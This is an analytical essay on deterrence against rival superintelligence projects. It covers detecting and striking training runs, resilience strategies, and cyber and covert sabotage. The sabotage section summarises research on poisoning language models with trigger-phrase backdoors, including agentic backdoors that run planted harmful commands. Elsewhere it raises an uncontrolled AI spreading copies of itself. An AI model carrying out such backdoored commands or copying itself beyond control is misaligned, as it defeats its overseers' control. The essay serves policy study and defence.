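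## The case for restraint and resilience instead of attack

A developer that expects its largest cluster to become a target will probably want to protect it. Several researchers, most of them at RAND, think governments should encourage this. They want the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to build those projects so that an attack would achieve little.

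### Too many targets and no clear moment

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month MAIM appeared. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises their objections. Their most concrete objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that China seems unable to fire its long-range missiles at the United States without leaving Americans unsure whether they are nuclear.

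Whether an attacker needs to hit hundreds of targets depends on its goal. One successful strike would interrupt the example run, which has only one site, but ending a country's AI development would require destroying most of an industry. The objection is therefore strong against attacks meant to end a project and weaker against those meant to delay one. It also applies more to missiles than to hacking, since hackers may be able to reach many sites at once.

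Even an attacker with the means would struggle to know when to use them. Rehman and colleagues see no obvious threshold, and they doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. A vague line can indeed deter the threatened state, which can stay well clear of it, but the state making the threat still has to decide when to attack, and a training run has no event as visible as a blackout to prompt that decision.

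Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack. A developer under threat would therefore have a reason to hurry. Mazarr repeats this objection in his essay, but it fits badly with his main argument that superintelligence will not bring such sudden power.

### Gradual and uneven arrival

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some of its advocates suggest. He also expects it to arrive unevenly, with AI perhaps becoming superhuman at some tasks years before others. He thinks biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to produce proportionate results. Different technical routes to superintelligence would make progress even more uneven.

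His other reason is that it takes time to benefit from an idea, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. Suppose an AI system worked out how to locate nuclear submarines, one of the fears behind MAIM. Its owner would still have to build the sensors, put them in the ocean and test them.

If Mazarr is right, no single moment justifies an attack. The model in the example run would be somewhat better than the one before it, and its military effects might be years away. Bombing the cluster on day 80 would delay one step out of many and risk a war.

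The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* makes a similar case even for very fast AI progress. Armed forces take much longer to test a breakthrough and change their plans than engineers take to produce it, especially when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. A leader who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would also have to gamble that the AI worked perfectly.

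The main challenge to these arguments is intelligence recursion. If automated research ran at the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the thousand steps might all happen within a year or two. Mazarr's point about manufacturing is less affected, because faster AI research does not by itself build sensors or missiles. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a big enough lead could still let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

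Mazarr accepts that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs. He finds it reassuring that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts reportedly see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Such beliefs seem to affect decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China reaching AGI first, in which participants' views of the first mover's advantage influenced how seriously they considered destabilising responses.

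Delaney's estimates show how much depends on such beliefs. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly predicts what will happen. These are one analyst's guesses, but if Chinese leaders came to share Mazarr's view, the first probability would fall, and so would the chance of an attack.

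### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his account, each side's secure second-strike capability kept the nuclear peace, whereas MAIM makes striking first a normal part of the relationship. He proposes four measures to restore the older arrangement, in which any attacker would expect retaliation.

Restraint and reassurance would begin with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI development. The United States could make its commitment official doctrine and avoid using new AI abilities to dominate other countries. Both governments could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

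Promises also face a prisoner's dilemma if each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both will then sabotage, although both would prefer that neither did. The incentives may change if AI itself is dangerous enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the race as several different games and shows that cooperation can become possible when the analysis includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems pursuing unintended goals.

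*Intelligence* means learning as much as possible about other countries' AI programmes, and detecting accidents and misuse early. Mazarr expects this to become more important than intelligence about foreign armed forces. Good information could calm a government that would otherwise assume the worst. It would also help that government choose targets, so it supports restraint only if the government still wants to avoid an attack.

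*Continued investment* is meant to keep the United States from falling so far behind that it panics. China could reason the same way, and if both countries are determined not to fall behind, they are in something close to a race. Mazarr would presumably answer that a race without sudden victories is tolerable.

The main proposal is *resilience*. Part of it would protect AI infrastructure by dispersing, concealing and hardening it, defending it against hackers and missiles, and keeping spare capacity. The rest would prepare society for the dangers Mazarr thinks are more likely than a sudden loss of power, such as a pathogen designed with AI or an AI-assisted attack on an electrical grid. Better computer security, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services under strain might remedy these dangers, but bombing a rival's data centers would not.

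These measures partly conflict, because if both countries conceal their data centers, each will find it harder to gather the intelligence meant to reassure it. Mazarr also offers little to people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, since no society could recover from that. He includes research on controlling AI as part of resilience, but nothing in his plan would stop a state that neglected that research.

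### The AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives well enough to strike back, so its owner is under less pressure to fire first. Frelinger and Mueller draw on this Cold War experience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They worry about an all-out race among states that believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

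They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disruption to American technological progress. They would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, which could otherwise encourage aggression. Their aim is to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course development takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

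The military countermeasures matter most for addressing the fear of Chinese dominance. If the United States could defend against whatever weapons a Chinese model helped design, it would have less reason to care whether the example run finished on day 90. Such defenses are easier to plan for familiar threats, such as better drones or cyberattacks, than for weapons nobody has imagined yet.

Resilience might also make losing the race to advanced AI less frightening. RAND has argued that even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could let a country that loses it pull ahead later. RAND was discussing disruption caused by AI, such as an incident that spreads through supply chains, not attacks on data centers. But a government that accepted the argument would have less reason to gamble on a strike.

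### Hardening backed by massive retaliation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive way to protect AI projects. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on the projects, harden them, and make it difficult for rivals to judge how advanced the projects were or where to strike. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky and do not recommend it outright, but they say it would preserve the option of a decisive American victory and is not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines.

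The United States has already made a vague threat of this kind. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of American nuclear policy, said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar statements as evidence that vague threats can deter. But if such threats do deter, China should also hesitate to hack the power plant that supplies an American data center, which is one of the milder attacks that MAIM relies on.

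The threat of massive retaliation has its own credibility problem. An American president might not want to start a nuclear war because hackers had shut down a cluster for a month, and Chinese leaders would know this. The threat is probably more believable as a response to missile strikes than to hacking, and least believable as a response to sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault.

### Exposed or protected data centers

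These proposals clash directly with MAIM over how a state should build its own data centers.

| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | Hardening with massive retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Remote and open to attack | Dispersed, concealed and hardened | Hardened |
| What rivals may learn | Enough to identify a dangerous project | The state's policy and intentions | As little as possible |
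| Main threat | Sabotage of a dangerous project | Retaliation for an attack | Massive retaliation for an attack |

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that fortifying a giant data center would look like a bid for dominance. If a rival hardened its project and also rejected transparency and negotiation despite escalating sabotage, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends hardening to make everyone less afraid of a surprise attack, though the construction would look the same in a rival's satellite images whatever its purpose.

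Both sides can find support in the Cold War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept American and Soviet cities vulnerable, but it let each country protect the missiles it would retaliate with, and even defend one field of silos. Leaving an AI cluster exposed gives its owner a reason for restraint if the cluster is mainly a valuable asset, like the cities, but invites a first strike if it is about to produce decisive weapons.

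Delaney recommends opposing policies to supporters of MAIM and supporters of an American race to superintelligence. Like Hendrycks, he advises supporters of MAIM against the strongest computer security, and he adds that a rival able to hack a project has less need to bomb it. He advises supporters of racing to harden data centers in advance and invest in distributed training. A state that kept out hackers but left its buildings exposed might therefore get the worst of both policies, since its rival could stop the project only with missiles.

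Hardening takes years, which also favours MAIM to some extent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a rival could sabotage the project during construction. A state that followed Mazarr's advice would have to rely on promises of restraint until the work was finished.

Leaving data centers exposed makes sense only if a short lead could become lasting dominance and attacks could do enough damage to prevent it. Protecting them on Mazarr's terms assumes that a state can tolerate a rival's temporary lead, and that its leaders will still believe this in a crisis. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a similar dispute over whether competitors would catch up with an early leader in AGI or the leader could entrench itself permanently. It finds that people often argue from competing intuitions, with no shared way to tell a temporary gain from a permanent one.

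The more aggressive strategy depends on rivals believing the threat of retaliation and on the United States keeping control of whatever it builds, but it does not require AI progress to be gradual. Hardening would protect a training run just as well if the run were about to produce a system that nobody could control.

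## Whether there is time between detection and completion

To stop the example run, a rival has to strike before the developer finishes on day 90. Before that it has to detect the run, confirm what it has found, decide to attack and carry out the attack. It is in time only if:

detection day + days to confirm + days to decide + days to execute < completion day

In the example, the rival detects the run on day 45, then takes 14 days to confirm the finding, 14 to decide and 7 to execute, so the attack lands on day 80. If confirmation and decision each took twice as long, it would land on day 108, 18 days too late.

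| Case | Detect | Confirm | Decide | Execute | Attack lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | Day 45 | 14 days | 14 days | 7 days | Day 80 |
| Slow confirmation and decision | Day 45 | 28 days | 28 days | 7 days | Day 108 |
| Late detection | Day 60 | 14 days | 14 days | 7 days | Day 95 |
| Late detection, attack prepared in advance | Day 60 | 14 days | 3 days | 1 day | Day 78 |

These lags are guesses, but a faster response would leave more time to detect the run. A rival that needs 35 days to respond has to notice the run by day 54. If it can respond in 18 days, it has until day 71.

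The attacker also has to estimate the completion day, which only the developer knows. A developer that suspected someone had found its cluster could stop early and keep a model nearly as good as the one it had planned. To prevent this, the attacker would have to act well before day 90, which could use up the ten days of slack in the example.

### What the attacker has to know

"Detection" covers learning that a run exists, where it is, what it is for and how far it has got. A state could bomb a building knowing only its location, but it would need to know the run's purpose to justify the attack and the run's progress to decide when to strike.

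Purchases may be the first sign of a secret project. At the chip prices in MIRI's draft agreement, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, which is hard to spend without leaving traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to follow key components across borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data center needs many specialised parts besides chips, so its suppliers' records could expose it. A whistleblower or a recruited employee might reveal the project more directly, perhaps before the chips arrive.

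Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but identified the buildings for only 15 percent of them. The 4.5 million chips without a known owner would fill 45 clusters like the one in the example. Epoch AI works from sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. An intelligence agency should do better, though its success would probably vary by country.

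Cooling equipment most clearly distinguishes a data center from other buildings, and infrared cameras may pick up the heat. An operator can try to disguise the equipment and the heat. Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be easier to fit out secretly than an underwater site, because the equipment could come in normal shipments and the staff would attract no attention. The underwater site would be much harder to find once built, though maintenance might reveal it. An agency may have its best chance of finding a site during the long construction, before day 1. It could then prepare for an attack without yet knowing what the site was for.

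A power meter on the site's supply cable could help establish the purpose, because power use rises and falls with each training step. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter that took at least two readings a second used this pattern to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes. An operator could hide training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows by varying the amount of work in each step, but the meter still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs over a full day.

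The disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result in small-scale training. If that held for the example run, the developer would need between 174 and 330 days instead of 90, so hiding the run from a meter would give the rival several extra months to find it by other means. However, these results come from simulated power data, and the method requires a meter at the site. Inspectors might be able to install one at a declared site, but spies can't do so at a hidden site they haven't found.

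A training run's progress is probably the hardest thing to learn from outside. A power record might show when training began, but not how long the developer intended to continue or how good the model was. For that, the rival would need someone inside the company or access to its communications. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests aiming such surveillance at AI developers, data centers and chip producers.

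### How false alarms use up time

Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can lead to many investigations. Kimpson and colleagues' daily test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If inspectors applied it to 500 data centers, roughly the number worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, they would get a false alarm every two days on average. With 14 days to check each one, about seven investigations would be open at any time. Other computing jobs with a similar rhythm would add to the total.

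Analysts would have to examine a real covert run alongside these cases without knowing which one it was. More staff would help with the routine checks, but less with the part that depends on a well-placed source. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also flood it with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. An agency is unlikely to recruit a useful insider in 14 days, so it needs to have one already.

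### Arnold's observability objections

In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold applied these doubts to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers. He thinks MAIM could work if states could see each other's progress clearly, but gives four reasons why they probably can't. Hendrycks and Khoja replied a month later in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. Their general reply, which they also gave Rehman and colleagues, is that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM.

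Arnold's first objection is that chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. RAND estimates that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Misjudging China's progress in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack, or it might overlook a new model design and never respond.

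This is a stronger objection to judging a model's ability than to finding the run. A hidden building with 100,000 chips would deserve investigation whatever algorithm its owners used. But if a developer could get the same result with 5,000 chips, the rival might not find the building.

The second problem is speed. Arnold thinks a developer might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that suspected this would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking immediately. It would also know that its rival faced the same choice, which gives each side a reason to attack first. In the inequality, a government can always save 14 days by skipping confirmation, but it would then be attacking on unchecked evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to Abecassis, that a recursion would be slow enough to leave time, applies here too.

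Arnold also argues that AI development is spread over too many places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and expects Chinese developers to be harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested that AI-assisted inspections could deal with dispersed projects in the distant future, but Arnold objects that these tools may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja describe later work on verification as promising but still at an early stage.

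Dispersal may also create more opportunities for discovery. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that inspecting even one site could produce evidence that exposes the rest, and that financial and procurement intelligence is well suited to finding such networks. It adds that no single method would defeat a determined state. Inspectors or agents would also have to get into that one site, and tracing the others from there would take time.

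Finally, Arnold thinks spying could make the situation worse. An agent sent to measure a rival's progress could steal the methods behind it, and the rival might respond with more secrecy or with false information that understated its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that agencies spy on rival AI projects anyway. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM would introduce espionage, but it does not show that the espionage would produce clear enough evidence.

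Their general reply has the same limitation. Ignorance is more dangerous under a policy that calls for attacks, even though a government that had never heard of MAIM would be just as poorly informed. A state that followed Mazarr's advice would also want to know what was inside the suspicious building, but it wouldn't have to decide by day 80 whether to destroy it.

### What can be ready beforehand

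Preparation can shorten the time it takes to decide on an attack and carry it out much more than the time it takes to confirm a suspected training run. Governments can settle in advance who may authorise an attack, what evidence that person should see and what legal advice applies. Military planners can keep a list of known data centers and the power plants that supply them. Hackers can enter networks long before anyone orders them to do damage, although this could be a provocation if discovered.

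Attackers might already have access to the data center. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an American government project built with existing supply chains could end up with Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers. An attacker with such access, if it worked, might need only a day to carry out an attack that would otherwise take a week.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have a clear goal, from "wicked" problems, which keep changing. They list preparing cyberattacks on data centers as tame, and surveilling rival AI projects and defining thresholds for escalation as wicked. A state could therefore have excellent cyber weapons and still lose a month deciding whether to use them.

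A target list cannot include a site that nobody has found, and access to a developer's office network may be useless against a new cluster isolated from it. A president can approve a plan in principle, but somebody still has to judge whether the evidence about a particular building is good enough. Automatic retaliation against any suspected run would eliminate the time spent on that decision, but it would turn some false alarms into attacks.

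### How long a recursion would last

If the red line is an intelligence recursion, the attacker has from the start of the recursion until the arrival of superintelligence to stop it. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks called a recursion "discernible and disruptable through sabotage". That is plausible if the recursion takes months to years, as he and Khoja forecast, but not if it takes days or weeks, as Abecassis fears.

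If a rival notices the recursion after 10 days and again needs 35 days to respond, it would attack on day 45. That is early if the recursion takes a year to reach superintelligence, but if it takes three weeks, even a rival that noticed on the first day would be too late. A slow recursion would still put the rival under pressure, because at the tenfold speed that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, those 45 days would contain about 15 months of ordinary AI progress. The rival would be attacking a far more advanced project than the one it had detected.

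No one has publicly reported a full recursion, but evidence from 2026 gives some idea of how much AI has accelerated AI research. METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants.

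OpenAI has published similar evidence about its own agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that their estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. On their own, the agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of those to write code for running finished models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, identifies the model as its first external release to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

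So far this looks more like the gradual process that Hendrycks and Khoja expect than a sudden leap. But a twofold acceleration with people in charge is weak evidence about how fast research would go without them. METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursion less than a year away. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario now think a superhuman AI researcher is most likely to arrive in 2027. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* is more cautious and says that progress could slow down as well as speed up. These forecasts are mostly about when a recursion might begin. Hendrycks and Abecassis disagree about how long it would last, and nobody has been able to test this.

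The investigation at Anthropic is better evidence about confirmation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the important evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the investigators and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. The investigators had 11 weeks and the company's cooperation. A foreign agency that started on day 45 and took as long would finish on day 122.

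The agency might also see only part of the evidence. In staff polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving at only about twice the earlier pace. A spy who had read only those polls might well have reported that recursive self-improvement was under way.

A developer can also cross a threshold without anyone being sure at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR, publishing about 16 weeks after that date, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also finished training three models between July and October without releasing them, so a rival relying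 on public releases would have missed all three completion dates.

Setting the red line earlier, at the construction of the cluster, as MIRI proposes, would make these judgements less urgent. Inspectors could also watch the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for doing so, including ways to identify covert projects, but the mechanisms are meant for states that have already agreed to restrictions. Without an agreement, the rival would mostly have to rely on spies.

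### Once the weights are finished

After day 90, destroying the cluster no longer prevents the model from existing. A finished model is a set of files that its developer can copy to other buildings or other countries. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Even if the attack on day 108 destroyed every chip at the original site, the developer could run a copy somewhere else.

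Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 25 of them could hold those two terabytes, and a few more would hold the working data. Thirty chips in an ordinary server room would be much harder to find than 100,000 in a building that draws 150 MW.

A late attack might still limit how much the developer could do with its model. Running thousands of copies of the model as AI researchers at high speed needs much more than one small group of chips, even if many copies share a single set of loaded weights. If the developer had no other large cluster, losing the one it trained on would slow recursive self-improvement. The attacker would then have to keep finding and disabling replacement clusters, which would gain time but not remove the model.

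Copies are especially troublesome for a state that fears loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an uncontrolled AI system that spreads copies of itself across scattered data centers. Even the original developer might then be unable to list every target.

A state that mainly fears falling behind could steal the model instead. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that this is possible at today's leading data centers. The weights are most valuable once training is finished, so such a state might deliberately let the run continue past day 90. After stealing them, it would have the same model as its rival, and a third state that fears loss of control would have two developers to worry about.

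## What cyberattack and covert sabotage can do to a run

If hackers or insiders could spoil the example run before day 90, the rival would not need to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some such attacks to cause severe disruption with "minimal diplomatic fallout", because training is unpredictable, which helps to hide them. MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance meticulously during training. They would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended and go back to the last good version, losing only some progress.

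Both claims are plausible because they concern different measurements. The training loss, a running measure of the model's prediction error, usually falls fairly smoothly, and engineers can quickly see if it jumps. The finished model's abilities are much harder to predict, as MIRI itself argues when it criticises MAIM's red line. Quiet sabotage would work as Hendrycks and colleagues hope only if it made the model worse while leaving the loss looking normal.

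How likely that is depends on what the attacker interferes with. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of target.

| Target | What the developer loses | When operators would notice | Can they roll back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Control over some of the model's behaviour, or general quality if much of the data is bad | Perhaps never for a planted behaviour, fairly soon for a large loss of quality | Only to a point before the model saw the bad data |
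| Training computation | Some progress, occasionally the whole model | Quickly if the loss jumps, perhaps never if it doesn't | Yes, if they can tell when the errors began |
| Hardware reliability | Computing time | At once for each failure, much later for the common cause | Yes, but failures continue until they find the cause |
| Power or cooling | Computing time, and perhaps equipment | At once | Yes, when the site is running again |

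### Errors in the computation

Faulty chips can corrupt a training run without any attacker. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the 419 interruptions during its Llama 3 run. At Meta's rate per chip, the example run would have about 60 such incidents in 90 days, which would make it easier for a saboteur to pass off deliberate errors as ordinary faults.

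To see what these faults do to a model, Ma and colleagues used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained identical models on a faulty machine and a healthy one at the same time, with settings that made all healthy machines produce exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the fault. The weights drifted apart, but the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem.

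But drifting weights do not necessarily make a worse model. Ma and colleagues also further trained an existing model with 7 billion weights on six question-answering tasks, and the errors that stayed hidden did little harm. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, with answers that differed from the healthy model's no more than if the training examples had been shuffled. The one error that ruined a model was easy to see because the loss jumped near the end of training. That model scored zero on a test where the healthy version scored 91 percent.

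Real faults are too rare and irregular to show how the damage grows with their frequency. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) therefore introduced errors on purpose, at rates far above those in real clusters. Its first experiment trained a small model for 1,000 steps. Errors in one step out of 1,000 made no measurable difference to the final loss, and errors in one out of 100 raised it only from 4.30 to 4.33. Errors in every step raised it to 7.38, which any developer would notice.

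They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights for 10,000 steps, with an error about every 100 steps that lasted up to five steps. The finished models were only as good as undisturbed ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. The example run would lose 27 to 36 days if it lost the same share of its progress. However, when the software repeated any step that looked suspicious, the models were as good as the undisturbed ones, and the checks slowed training by only about 1 percent.

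A more elaborate defence gave similar results. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the training of two models, each with roughly a billion weights or fewer, close to fault-free training. The defence added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to running time. That would add one and a half to six days to the example run, a delay that a developer expecting sabotage might gladly accept.

These results support MIRI's position, but they come from small models and accidental or random errors. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single chip and switched the errors off while the software repeated a step. A saboteur would leave them on if possible, choose errors that the checks tend to miss, and perhaps tamper with the checks. On a large cluster, one chip's error can also spread to all the other chips when they exchange results. The experiments show that developers can handle ordinary corruption with little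 overhead, but not that sabotage would fail.

### Poisoned data

An attacker might instead slip harmful examples into the text a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

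The attack planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so the result does not show that 250 documents can ruin a model. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only while the model otherwise seems to work properly.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a backdoor survives post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1 percent poison, then on clean data to operate a computer. In the most successful version of the attack, the largest model carried out a planted harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test requests that contained the trigger. The smallest did so on 13.1 percent.

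Poisoning barely changed the models' general ability. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 models with poison in 1 percent of their post-training data. In 36 comparisons with clean models, scores differed by an average of one percentage point, and the poisoned model did slightly better in 16 of them.

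A state that wants to keep a rival from having a powerful model gains little by planting a hidden flaw that leaves the model just as capable. It might be able to exploit the flaw later, but only if the developer never found out, and the flaw would not deter anyone while it stayed secret. A state that fears loss of control has even less reason to plant one.

Lowering a model's general quality takes much more poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this with models of 135 million to 1.3 billion weights. They used perplexity, written *P* below, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training text, the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows

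Δ(ε) = P(poisoned) / P(clean) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage, and if a is 2, it does a hundredth. The simplest theory predicts 2. It treats the clean model as resting at the bottom of a valley, where height stands for error. A little poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a valley the height rises with the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, and they attribute this to rare kinds of text that have an outsized influence on training. For large models, their theory puts a near 1 early in training and higher later on, so a tiny dose should do little general harm.

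If noticeable damage required poisoning 1 percent of a training set of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), an attacker would need 100 billion poisoned tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. An outsider is unlikely to get that much into the data unnoticed. An insider who controls the data might, but the developer should then be able to detect the poisoning from the training loss.

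Poisoning the data may also come too late. In the example, the rival discovers the run on day 45, when the developer has probably already collected its data and used half of it. Poison on the public web could also end up in the models of every other developer that collects the same pages, including the attacker's own. But if the developer found poison spread evenly through its data, it could not fix the model by returning to a version saved a few days earlier, because the model would have been learning from the poison since the start. It might not have to start again, though, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor.

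### Failing machines, power and cooling

Cyberattacks that make chips fail more often would waste the developer's time without damaging the model. Hendrycks and colleagues class such attacks as covert sabotage. They are probably the easiest kind to hide, since a cluster of 100,000 chips might stop every half hour even without sabotage.

Suppose each stop adds five minutes, so that 30 minutes of useful work normally takes 35. If sabotage doubled the number of stops, the same work would take 40 minutes, and the 90-day run would last about 103 days. Operators would see the extra failures at once but might spend weeks suspecting a bad batch of parts or a software update. They could also lose patience and replace the affected equipment without finding the cause.

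If hackers shut off the power or cooling without damaging the equipment, the run can resume from its last checkpoint as soon as the site is working again. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, operators restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. An attack that wrecked large transformers or cooling equipment could keep a site down for much longer, but the hackers would have to break into the computer network and also get past the safety devices that protect such machinery.

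Fear of further sabotage might delay a run more than the original damage does. A developer that discovers intruders on day 80 must decide whether it still trusts its code, its data and the model. If it stops for two weeks to check them, the run ends on day 104, even if the intruders changed nothing. A developer in a hurry might skip the check, and its rival would then gain very little.

### Stuxnet

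The best-known real case of such sabotage is Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their comparison. It targeted the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to enrich it for nuclear fuel or, at higher concentrations, weapons. The malware reached the industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges and made the machines run in ways that damaged them, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

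The attackers needed years to prepare. The security company Symantec traced the earliest known version of Stuxnet to 2005 and found it in circulation by 2007. The best-documented damage came in late 2009 or early 2010, a few months before security researchers discovered the malware in June 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, which is consistent with MIRI's figure of 11 percent.

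People disagree much more about how far this set Iran back. Obama administration officials reportedly put the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In 2013 the analyst Ivanka Barzashka argued that Stuxnet had done little to slow enrichment and may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix.

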